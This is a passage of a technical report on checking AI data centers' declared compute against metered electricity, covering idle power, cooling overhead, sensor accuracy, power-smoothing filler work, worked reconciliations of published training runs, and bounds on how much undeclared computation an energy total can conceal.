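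The operator can change these values. A driver setting removed 95% or more of the extra draw, with no measured delay to requests on the H100 and A100. Idle draw also varies between machines of the same type. In a production system that Vadari monitored for 18 days, seven H100s with a program loaded averaged 146 W, compared with 122 W in the controlled test.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, of which 30,000 are idle. If the verifier assumes each idle chip draws 122 W but the operator has reduced that to 72 W, the verifier overestimates the idle draw by 1.5 MW. That is enough to hide about 2,400 of those chips running at full power. The verifier would therefore have to measure idle draw on the operator's own machines and check that the settings stayed the same.

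Chips also wait in the middle of a job, for example when the GPUs training a model stop to exchange results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, report that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while it calculates and close to its idle power during the exchange. Newkirk and colleagues show the same pattern in eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, where power dropped on all eight at once. Power also falls when a job pauses to save its progress. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, it fell nearly to the level of a GPU with a program loaded but no work to do. When GPUs were steadily serving customers, however, power never dropped to the idle level between requests.

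The declared chip-hours include these pauses, so a verifier that measured active power only while the chips were calculating would overestimate the expected energy use.

### How much time and energy idling takes

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power draw of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They call a GPU "execution-idle" when a program is loaded but, for at least five seconds, computing and memory activity stay below 5% and data traffic stays below 1 GB per second. In jobs of two hours or more, GPUs spent 15% of the time in this state, using 10% of the energy. They spent another 24% of the time with no program loaded yet, using 7% of the energy, and the remaining 61% on active work, using 83% of the energy.

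The GPUs do not drop into a lower-power state during a long wait. In a separate test, they were still drawing elevated power after 2,048 seconds without work.

Once a program was loaded, GPUs in serving jobs were idle for 61% of the time and used 48% of their energy while idle, compared with 13% and 6% for training jobs. Serving jobs idled more because requests arrive in bursts and the model has to stay loaded between them. These numbers come from an academic cluster in which most of the GPUs were workstation or mid-range models, and a busy commercial service may idle less. When Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from commercial services on L40S GPUs, idling accounted for 7% to 65% of the energy.

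A declaration has to specify how the operator counts hours in which a model is loaded but has no requests to process. If the operator counts them as serving, the average power of a serving hour could lie almost anywhere between the idle level and the chip's power limit. The verifier would need request records to narrow that range.

Energy use also depends on how the operator distributes requests. In one test, Lei and colleagues concentrated requests on a few of eight GPUs and slowed the clocks of the others. GPU energy fell to 56% of its previous level, although average utilization hardly changed. Responses also became much slower, which would deter many commercial services from going so far.

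### From single servers to a whole site

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) used measurements of individual jobs to simulate a whole facility. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, they recorded power ten times a second on servers with four H100 GPUs and two CPUs each. The jobs were fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model, training an image generator, and generating text with another 70-billion-parameter model. An idle server drew about 420 W, or 12% of the combined 3,520 W rating of its GPUs and CPUs. When 16 servers trained the image generator, their total power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kW.

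They then simulated a year at a 10 MW site with about 2,840 of these servers, in steps of one minute. The jobs were the two kinds of training they had measured, and their timing followed records from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. At average occupancies of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the site drew 2.38, 3.56, 4.74 and 5.91 MW. These four results lie on a straight line:

$$\text{average power} \approx 1.2\ \text{MW} + 5.9\ \text{MW} \times \text{occupancy}$$

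Occupancy is the share of servers running a job, so it corresponds to active chip-hours divided by all chip-hours. Together, the servers draw 1.2 MW when idle, which is half of the site's consumption at 20% occupancy. Each occupied server adds about 2.1 kW to this idle draw.

With this line, a verifier could convert an average reading of 4.74 MW into an occupancy of 60%. But the line depends on the mix of jobs. A busy server drew about 2.5 kW in the training simulation and about 2.8 kW in a second simulation, of a 1 MW site that served customers. At a 10 MW site, an average of 5.3 MW would imply an occupancy of about 60% if the servers handled this customer work, and 70% if they ran the training jobs. An operator could therefore shift the estimate by ten percentage points by misdeclaring the kind of work.

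Even with every server busy, the training site peaked at 73% of its rated power and the serving site at 80%. The simulations leave out cooling and distribution losses, and the underlying measurements cover only the GPUs and processors, so a real grid meter would read higher.

### Cooling and power usage effectiveness

Google has published a breakdown of the energy of a working service that includes these overheads. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured power at the power supplies of the machines behind the Gemini app. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh):

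| Part of the system | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The whole service used 1.72 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that its active accelerators used. The idle share is much lower than in the university cluster. It may be lower partly because Google says it moves models between machines as demand changes, and partly because the idle category covers only machines classed as idle, so short gaps on active machines may count as active. The breakdown excludes the network between machines, whose energy use Google considers negligible for a text prompt.

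Energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in the preceding year, mostly because of improvements to the models. A verifier that used the number of prompts to estimate how much energy went to serving customers would have to update its figure for energy per prompt every few months.

The overhead corresponds to a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, which is Google's average across its data centers. Other published values for AI are slightly higher. Meta planned for 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical equipment for every 2.7 MW of computing, which implies 1.11. AI Energy Score, a benchmark that measures only GPU energy, suggests using 1.2 to add the overhead.

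PUE is usually an annual average, but monthly values can differ. At one of Meta's main switchboards, Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling power rose in summer and at times exceeded the planned level. If a site's PUE averages 1.09 over the year but reaches 1.12 in July, a verifier using the annual figure would overestimate July's computing energy by almost 3% and might suspect an honest operator. In winter, the verifier would underestimate computing energy and could miss undeclared work.

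PUE also changes with load, because part of the overhead is fixed. If a site's overhead is 1 MW plus 5% of its computing power, its PUE is 1.10 with 20 MW of computing and 1.25 with 5 MW. A new data center that has filled only some of its racks may therefore have a high PUE even if its cooling technology is efficient.

Liquid cooling can raise PUE while reducing total electricity use. The fans inside an air-cooled server run on the server's power supply, so their energy counts as computing. If a server uses 100 units of energy, 10 of them for fans, and the building adds 10 more, the PUE is 110/100, or 1.10. Suppose liquid cooling eliminates the fans and adds 3 units for pumps in the building. The total falls from 110 to 103, but the server's use falls from 100 to 90, so the PUE rises to 103/90, or 1.14.

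The opposite happens when cooling equipment counts as computing. Meta's site has no central supply of cooling liquid, so each GPU rack has two cooling racks beside it that circulate liquid and blow the heat into the air. The cooling racks draw power from the same panels as the GPUs and use about 3% as much as the servers, or 3.5 MW across the site. Counting them as computing equipment would lower a PUE of 1.11 to 1.08 without saving any electricity. A verifier that accepted the lower figure and overlooked the cooling racks would attribute the 3.5 MW to computing, which is as much power as 2,600 of the site's GPUs use, including their share of the rest of the rack.

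A panel meter would not correct this mistake, because its reading includes both kinds of rack. The operator and the verifier therefore have to agree on which fans and pumps to count in PUE.

### How accurate the readings are

The meter at the grid connection is probably the most accurate instrument in the chain. Utilities bill large customers using revenue-grade meters, for which the American standard ANSI C12.20 defines accuracy classes including 0.2% and 0.5%. At high voltages, the meter works through instrument transformers, which add a small error. Even a 0.5% error at a 150 MW site is 0.75 MW, much less than the uncertainty about cooling.

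Sensors on the chips are less accurate. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour studied the built-in power sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked some against an external meter. Nvidia documented the readings as accurate to within 5 W, but the error was about 5%, or 35 W on a chip drawing 700 W. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also measured power during only a quarter of the running time. If a job's power rises and falls quickly, the sensor may measure mostly the peaks or mostly the troughs. Repeated runs of one short program on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 W.

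Nvidia has since improved the interface. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a 2023 driver update added instantaneous readings to the averages the software already returned, though the readings still update only about ten times a second. That rate is sufficient for a monthly energy total, but not always for recognizing training by its power trace. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared the readings of a server with four H100s against a calibrated laboratory meter on its power supplies. The laboratory meter's error was 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. A verifier could calibrate a sample of servers in the same way.

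Random sensor errors mostly cancel out across thousands of chips, but an error shared by all chips of one model does not. If all of Meta's GPUs ran at 960 W and their sensors read 5% low, the measured total would be about 4 MW too low. Even if the sensors were perfect, their readings would pass through software that the operator controls.

Rack power supplies also have sensors, and Meta found that theirs consistently read too high compared with an oscilloscope and with the sensors in the panels. Ardestani and colleagues suspect that this is due to how the supplies average their readings and to a deliberately cautious design. An operator can tolerate high readings because they protect against overload. But a verifier that used these sensors to determine how much power the declared work needs would overestimate the energy that an accurate grid meter should record.

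### Batteries, power floors and filler computation

Protecting the grid from power swings can further weaken the link between metered power and useful work. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), training, unlike inference, causes repeated power swings across whole facilities. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Swings at the natural frequencies of generators or long transmission lines can damage equipment or destabilize the grid. Operators can smooth the swings by storing energy or by making the chips use more of it.

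Batteries and capacitors can smooth a data center's power draw by discharging during peaks and recharging during troughs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that capacitor shelves in the racks can cover milliseconds to seconds, while batteries for the whole site can cover minutes. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply with a battery that stretches a few-millisecond jump in power over 30 seconds or more. A meter upstream of such a battery records the smoothed load, so detecting the original swings would require a meter between the battery and the servers. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes that thermal storage can shift cooling's electricity use by hours, so the PUE for a single hour may mean little.

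Battery storage has little effect on a monthly total. A battery that could run a 100 MW site for an hour would hold 100 megawatt-hours, about 0.14% of what the site uses in a month. Charging and discharging losses add to this, but a verifier could meter the battery separately.

Filler computation is harder to deal with because the chips actually consume the energy. When a GPU pauses to exchange results, software keeps its power draw up by giving it pointless arithmetic. Meta's version can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, slows the training job by less than 3% and can be switched on with a single software setting. It eliminated the site-wide power pulses from a training job. Oracle also runs filler on its training clusters, as it describes in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

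Nvidia has built a similar function into its hardware. On the GB200, an operator can set a minimum power for each GPU, up to 90% of its rating, and choose how long the GPU holds that minimum after its work stops. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes how the next model, the GB300, combines power caps, energy storage and deliberate power burning. Choukse and colleagues applied a simulated 90% floor to power readings from a real training job and found that it raised total energy use by 10.5%.

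An overhead of this size gives an operator a plausible explanation for a high meter reading. The operator could also replace the filler with real work. Choukse and colleagues consider filling the gaps with a useful low-priority job, but object that saving and restoring the job's state takes time, which delays the smoothing and slows the main job. An operator that solved this problem could run undeclared work on energy that the verifier had attributed to filler.

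An operator that wants to overstate its compute could also run filler on idle chips until the metered consumption matched the declaration. This uses electricity and wears out the hardware, but it is technically simple.

For an honest operator, a power floor makes chip-hours easier to check and FLOP harder, because active chips draw nearly constant power however much they calculate. The verifier would still need to know when the floor was in use. The GB200 has a counter that tracks wear from its smoothing function, and this wear depends on how often the function runs and how much extra energy it burns. An operator's account of its filler might be easier to confirm if the verifier could read the counter without relying on the operator's software.

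## A worked reconciliation of one month's declaration

Errors in active power, idle draw and PUE all enter the same calculation, so their combined effect determines how much we can learn from a meter. The first part of this example uses an invented site, declaration and error margins. The second part applies the same arithmetic to real training runs.

### An invented site

The site has 50,000 identical accelerators. In a 720-hour month it has 36 million chip-hours available, of which the operator declares 25.2 million active and 10.8 million idle. The verifier assumes that an active chip draws 1.1 kW and an idle chip 0.25 kW, both including a share of the server and network, so the formula needs no separate term for other equipment. It assumes a PUE of 1.2. With hours in millions, the expected energy in gigawatt-hours (GWh) is

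$$1.2 \times (25.2 \times 1.1 + 10.8 \times 0.25) = 1.2 \times (27.72 + 2.70) = 36.5\ \text{GWh}$$

This is an average load of about 51 MW. The idle chips account for 30% of the hours but only 9% of the energy.

If one idle chip-hour becomes an active one, the meter reading rises by 1.2 × (1.1 − 0.25), or 1.02 kWh. Dividing an energy error by 1.02 kWh therefore gives the number of undeclared chip-hours that would change the reading by the same amount.

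| Source of error | Margin | Effect on expected energy (GWh) | Equivalent active chip-hours (millions) | Share of declared active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power | ±10% | ±3.33 | 3.3 | 13% |
| Idle power | ±20% | ±0.65 | 0.6 | 3% |
| PUE | ±0.03 | ±0.91 | 0.9 | 4% |
| All three, independent | | ±3.51 | 3.4 | 14% |
| All three, worst direction | | ±4.89 | 4.8 | 19% |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the fourth row is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

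$$\sqrt{3.33^2 + 0.65^2 + 0.91^2} = 3.51\ \text{GWh}$$

This is just under 10% of the expected energy but 14% of the declared active hours, because the expected total includes the idle draw of every chip. The 3.4 million chip-hours amount to almost 4,800 chips running all month.

The worst-direction figure is safer if the errors share a cause. Hot weather, for example, can raise both the cooling load and the power of the servers' fans. The figure is also safer if the operator supplies all three values, because it can choose each one in its own favor.

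If each margin is one standard deviation, about one honest site in three would miss its expected energy by more than the 3.5 GWh threshold. A verifier could reduce false alarms by doubling the threshold to 7 GWh, but that would correspond to 6.9 million chip-hours, or 27% of the declaration.

### The error that dominates

The error in active power contributes about 90% of the sum of squares. Knowing the idle draw and the PUE exactly would therefore reduce the combined error only from 3.5 to 3.3 GWh.

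Even ±10% may be hard to achieve from general figures. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) gives the typical draw of a GPU as 60–80% of its rated power, which is ±14% around the midpoint. If calibration on a sample of the site's own servers reduces the error in active power to ±2%, the combined error falls to 1.3 GWh, or 1.3 million chip-hours, which is 5% of the declaration. In the worst case, it is 9%.

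Suppose the meter shows 39.0 GWh, 2.5 GWh more than expected. Before calibration, the gap is within the combined error, so the verifier has little reason to object. After calibration, the same gap is nearly twice the combined error, and the operator has to explain about 2.5 million chip-hours.

PUE is then the largest remaining source of error, and operators may not know it to within 0.03. Morrison, Na and colleagues report in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) that the provider of one data center they used put its PUE between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on how busy the site was. An uncertainty of ±0.05 in PUE would raise the calibrated error at the invented site from 5% to 7%. Metering the computing equipment separately from the cooling would remove most of this error.

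### Why a longer observation does not help

Averaging over time reduces random errors. If the average power of an active chip varied independently by ±10% from day to day, its monthly average would vary by about ±1.8% and its yearly average by about ±0.5%.

A wrong assumption about average chip power is a systematic error that repeats every month. If active chips at the invented site actually draw an average of 1.0 kW, the verifier's expected energy is 3.0 GWh too high in the first month and 36 GWh too high after a year. The expected total also grows twelvefold, so the error remains 8%.

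A long record makes changes easier to see. If the meter reads 3 GWh below the expected value for six months and then matches it while the declared work stays the same, the verifier has a reason to investigate. But an operator that had hidden the same amount of work since the first reading would produce no such change.

### Research hours declared as customer serving

Suppose the 25.2 million active hours were actually 15 million hours of research and 10.2 million of customer serving, but the operator declares 5 million of the research hours as serving. The declared research share falls from about 60% to 40%. If both uses draw 1.1 kW, the expected energy and the meter reading both stay at 36.5 GWh, so the check would miss the change even with a perfect meter and exact power values.

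A difference in power between the two uses would help expose the false declaration only if it were large. If serving drew 1.0 kW per chip, the false declaration would imply 0.6 GWh less than the true one, which is less than half of the calibrated error of 1.3 GWh. To shift the total by the full 1.3 GWh, the two uses would have to differ by about 0.22 kW per chip, or 20% of the active power. Without calibration, they would have to differ by almost 0.6 kW.

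### Training runs with calculated energy

Real data can test the method only if the GPU-hours and the energy come from separate records. Public data of this kind is scarce. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found or derived GPU-hours for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) explains that researchers usually lack exact power readings, so they estimate energy by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed GPU power and a PUE. Dividing that estimate by the GPU-hours gives back the assumed power multiplied by the PUE, so it can't test the method.

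Apertus is a family of open Swiss language models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh for the main training runs of the latest version, or about 0.56 kWh per GPU-hour. The energy figure is the number of hours multiplied by an assumed 560 W for each Nvidia GH200 module, which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor. It excludes cooling and the rest of the building's electricity use.

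The assumption is plausible, since the supercomputer caps each module at 660 W, but it could be quite inaccurate. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the modules as typically limited by power during language-model training. Modules that stayed at the cap throughout would have used 18% more energy than the published figure. Pauses lower the average, and the larger of the two Apertus 1.5 models lost about 30% of its potential progress to start-up, saving and stalls. Finding out how far these effects offset each other would require a meter.

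A report's GPU-hour and energy figures can also cover different things. The first Apertus report, *Apertus* (2025), gives about 6 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh for training its largest model. That works out to 0.83 kWh per GPU-hour, or 830 W, which is well above the 660 W cap and the 560 W that the report again assumes. The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime and model loading. The 5 GWh instead matches 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is the report's estimate of a realistic training time including overheads. A verifier who compared the two figures would find almost 50% too much energy, even though nobody had hidden any work.

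BLOOM, an open model from 2022, is an older example. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, report 1,082,990 GPU-hours and 433,196 kWh. They could not record power for the whole run, so they used the A100 GPUs' 400 W rating instead, which gives exactly 0.40 kWh per GPU-hour.

The part of the French supercomputer Jean Zay on which BLOOM was trained was measured drawing 27 kW with the servers off, another 64 kW with the servers on but idle, and another 109 kW during training. BLOOM used an average of 384 GPUs, so the total of 200 kW comes to 0.52 kW per GPU, including network, storage and cooling.

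This measurement allows a rough check of the calculated energy. At 200 kW, the 118-day run would have used about 568 MWh. Luccioni and colleagues added 257 MWh for idle equipment to the 433 MWh from the rated power, for a total of 690 MWh, 22% more. Their total is probably higher because the GPUs drew less than their rated power and because that rating already includes their idle draw, so adding the 257 MWh counts it twice.

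### Training runs with partly measured energy

The developers of the OLMo models, at the Allen Institute for AI, logged GPU power on one server at least several times a second and extrapolated to the others (Morrison et al., 2025). Their experiments before the final training runs took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh, or 0.68 kWh per GPU-hour. The GPUs were H100s, rated at 700 W, and drew over 600 W during training but about 100 W while saving the model. The energy figure leaves out CPUs, fans and other server parts, so it should be well below a meter reading for the same work.

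The total also seems to mix two definitions of energy. Experiments on 7-billion-parameter models average 0.73 kWh per GPU-hour, and those on 13-billion-parameter models average 0.61 kWh. Dividing 0.73 by the assumed PUE of 1.2 also gives 0.61, so the first figure probably includes the building's overhead and the second does not. The published carbon emissions are consistent with this explanation. A verifier could easily mistake such a difference for one in chip power.

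For the next generation, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) published the hours and energy for each training stage in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They multiplied the GPUs' power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. The 32-billion-parameter model's first and longest stage took 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 MWh, or 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour. Without the PUE, this is 1.13 kW per GPU, compared with 0.99 kW per GPU for the eight-GPU server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Part of the difference may be the network and storage, which a meter on a single server misses. But they measured only the GPU's share of the 1.13 kW, about 0.65 kW.

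Other estimates use different multipliers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that GPUs used about two-thirds of their servers' power, which implies a factor of 1.5. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) assumes a factor of 1.3 and a PUE of 1.08. For an H100 drawing 600 W, its method gives 0.84 kWh per GPU-hour, while the Olmo 3 method gives 1.25 kWh, almost 50% more.

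The energy per GPU-hour also changed during Olmo 3's training. In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generates answers and another uses the scores of those answers to adjust the model. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the first group used 1.25 kWh per GPU-hour and the second used 0.44 kWh, because it spent about 75% of its time waiting for answers. A verifier who applied the first training stage's 1.35 kWh to the second group's 27,400 hours would expect about 37,000 kWh, three times the published 12,100 kWh. The true gap may be smaller, because the constant factor of 1.74 is right only if processors and fans use less power whenever the GPUs do.

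Operators and verifiers must also agree on what counts as a chip. Some of Olmo 3's training data came from AMD MI250X accelerators, each of which contains two large dies. Morrison and colleagues counted each die as a GPU, for a total of 4.9 million GPU-hours. Counting whole accelerators would halve the GPU-hours and double the energy per GPU-hour.

### A partition with monitored electricity

Jean Zay's newer H100 partition provides a better test. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) scales monitored electricity consumption from the last 273 days of 2025 to a full year. The partition's computing and storage used 8,512 MWh, and cooling and power conditioning brought the total to 10,299 MWh. Its 1,456 GPUs were used for 11.39 million of the 12.75 million available GPU-hours. That is 0.90 kWh per used GPU-hour,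 or 0.75 kWh without cooling and power conditioning.

| System or training run | Chip | kWh per chip-hour | What the energy covers | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | A100 | 0.40 | GPUs | Hours × rated power |
| BLOOM's partition | A100 | 0.52 | Servers, network, storage, cooling | Separate measurement of power |
| OLMo experiments (2025 paper) | H100 | 0.68 | GPUs, mostly with building overhead | GPU power on one server, extrapolated |
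| Olmo 3 32B, first stage | H100 | 1.35 | Whole data center | GPU power × assumed overheads |
| Apertus 1.5 | GH200 | 0.56 | GPU and processor modules | Hours × assumed power |
| Jean Zay, 2025 | H100 | 0.90 | Whole partition, with storage and idle time | Monitored electricity |

Comparing Jean Zay's power use with expected server power requires subtracting the electricity used by idle GPUs and storage from the total. Vercellino and colleagues measured roughly 0.1 kW per GPU on idle four-GPU servers. At that rate, the 1.36 million unused GPU-hours account for about 140 MWh. Storage for the whole supercomputer used 935 MWh, but the H100 partition's share is unclear. Depending on that share, an active GPU and its part of the server drew between 0.65 and 0.73 kW.

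A verifier that used the Brookhaven figure of 0.99 kW would have expected about 11,400 MWh before cooling, a third more than the partition consumed. The busy four-GPU servers in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations averaged 0.63 to 0.70 kW per GPU, which is much closer to the partition's actual consumption. Jean Zay also has four GPUs per server, and many jobs there probably leave the GPUs partly idle. A value from another site can therefore be wrong by much more than the ±10% in the invented example, even for the same model of chip.

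At Jean Zay, the number of chips limits undeclared work more tightly than the electricity consumption does. The declaration already accounts for 89% of the available GPU-hours, so undeclared work could add at most 1.36 million GPU-hours, or 12% of the declared total, regardless of how much power each chip draws. The invented site has room for much more undeclared work because 30% of its hours are supposedly idle.

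The test might also miss a dishonest operator, because the same computing center supplied both the hours and the electricity data. It does not check the hours of individual projects either. The language model Lucie 7B used 574,564 GPU-hours on the partition, and Léobet and colleagues assigned it a share of the partition's footprint in proportion to those hours. At 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour, its share of the electricity would be about 520 MWh. If its developers had overstated their hours by 10%, this figure would also have been 10% higher.

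## How much undeclared computation an energy total can conceal

The margins in the monthly reconciliation allow for the verifier's uncertainty about how much power honest work needs. A dishonest operator can exploit that uncertainty because it controls the software, the number format, the clock speed and the chip's idle settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much computation it could hide in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, released in October 2026 and revised in November. Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could have computed in the same period.

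### Two assumptions

The calculation assumes that the sensor sits on the power supply, outside the chip, and that the operator cannot alter its readings. Kimpson and colleagues also ignore random noise in the readings, since it averages out over a long period. Equipment this secure may not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as items that someone still has to develop or find among existing products.

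The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a matching meter reading cannot confirm. β therefore includes undeclared work done in addition to the declared work, but not undeclared work that replaced it.

A verifier would therefore need separate evidence that the declared work took place. Cryptographic protocols can prove that a training run happened, but they require the operator's cooperation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using a cluster's data traffic as evidence of what ran on it. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running samples of the work, but this would first require tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

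### The energy limit and the capacity limit

At any moment, a chip's power is

$$P = rF + P_0$$

Here *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy per operation. The overhead *P*<sub>0</sub> is the power that does not depend on the amount of computation, such as leakage and idle draw. A meter measures only *P*. If a chip uses 100 joules above its overhead, it could have done 50 trillion operations at 2 picojoules (pJ) each or 100 trillion at 1 pJ.

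To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could have produced. The highest such total combines the highest plausible energy per operation, *r*<sub>hi</sub>, with the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work actually ran at the lowest energy per operation, *r*<sub>lo</sub>, and the lowest overhead, the operator has energy to spare:

$$\text{spare energy} = (r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}) \times \text{declared operations} + \Delta P_0 \times \text{time}$$

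Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead. Dividing the spare energy by *r*<sub>add</sub>, the least energy that an additional operation can cost, gives the number of undeclared operations it could pay for. Dividing again by the machine's capacity gives the energy limit:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{add}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{add}}\,F_{\text{max}}}$$

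*F*<sub>max</sub> is the chip's peak rate in the declared number format, and *h* is the declared utilization, the share of that peak that the declared work uses. The limit rises with *h* because the verifier's uncertainty applies to every declared operation, so more undeclared computation can be hidden when there is more declared work.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. Declared work with a utilization of *h* occupies the chip for at least a share *h* of the period, even at peak speed, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. The undeclared work may use a faster number format. If γ (gamma) is the ratio of its peak rate to that of the declared format, the capacity limit is

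$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

β is the smaller of the two limits. One rises with declared utilization and the other falls, so the worst case for the verifier is normally the point where they meet. With *s* for the slope of the energy limit and *b* for its constant term, this is at

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s + b}{s + \gamma}$$

The capacity limit overstates how much undeclared computation the operator could run. A chip that trains a model at 40% utilization is usually busy or waiting for data the whole time, but the formula treats 60% of the period as free for other work.

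### Energy per operation on an A100

A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. A chip's switching power is αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, C is its total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, its rate is Nf, and the energy per operation is

$$r = \frac{\alpha C V^2}{N}$$

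The clock speed cancels out, but it still matters indirectly because a faster clock needs a higher voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy of one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 in 60 variants, combining five number formats, two ways of storing data and six kinds of input values. They could not control the clock, so they estimated the effect of voltage from typical chip behavior.

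| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

An operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 pJ across all formats, a 25-fold range. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, which includes the 1.28 pJ implied by the A100's datasheet.

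Energy use depends on the input values because they determine how many bits flip from one step to the next. Zeros take the least energy, and values resembling those in a real model take nearly as much as patterns designed to flip every bit. Real training would therefore rarely come close to 1.10 pJ. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that the A100's power could vary by up to 67% for the same multiplication with different values. In a test on the newer B300 in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), different values changed the running time of otherwise identical multiplications, possibly because values that took more energy forced the chip to slow its clock to stay within its power limit.

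The location of the data made little difference because a large matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches. Location may matter more on other chips and for other workloads. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 17.9% of the energy of a large 8-bit matrix multiplication on a B200 to moving data, even though the transfers did not delay the arithmetic.

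The energy a job uses also depends on the program that runs it. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication with a version that emulates it in 16-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia's GB200, the emulation was about 40% more energy-efficient on average for large matrices. A verifier that knew only the size of a declared 32-bit job would have to allow for both versions.

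To measure the energy used by an additional operation, Kimpson and colleagues kept a declared job constant and added different amounts of arithmetic in a ten-second window. Each additional operation on zeros used 0.53 pJ in 8-bit and 0.77 pJ in 16-bit. In the formula, they used the lower ends of the statistical margins, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ. The 8-bit figure is below the 0.79 pJ from the main test because it excludes background power, which the chip draws whether or not it does the extra work.

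The overhead ranged from 62.9 W before any program started to 96.2 W just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widens this range to between 59.8 and 101.0 W, a band of 41.2 W.

### The worst case

In the main scenario, the verifier knows that the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and the operator does its undeclared work in 8-bit. The A100's peak rate is 624 trillion operations per second in 8-bit and 312 trillion in 16-bit, so γ is 2. The other two values are

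$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} = 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} = 0.26$$

The picojoules and the trillions cancel in the second fraction. With these values, the worst case is β = 1.16, at a declared utilization of 42%.

In one second, the chip could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations, and the operator declares 131 trillion. The verifier's uncertainty about the energy of the declared operations is 131 trillion × 1.09 pJ, or 143 joules, and the overhead band adds 41 joules, for a total of 184. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion undeclared 8-bit operations, or 1.16 times the number of 16-bit operations the chip could do in that second. The declared work takes 42% of the second at full speed, and the remaining 58% is just long enough for the undeclared work.

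β can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in the declared 16-bit format. A value above 1 means the undeclared 8-bit operations could outnumber all the 16-bit operations the chip could have done in the period. They would still take up only 58% of the chip's time. Because 8-bit operations are less precise than 16-bit ones, their count overstates the useful work they do.

If the undeclared work must also run in 16-bit, γ falls to 1, each additional operation uses at least 0.76 pJ, and the worst case drops to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for hidden training of a frontier model, which they think 8-bit integers could not support. The assumption is harder to justify for research inference, which often runs in low-precision formats.

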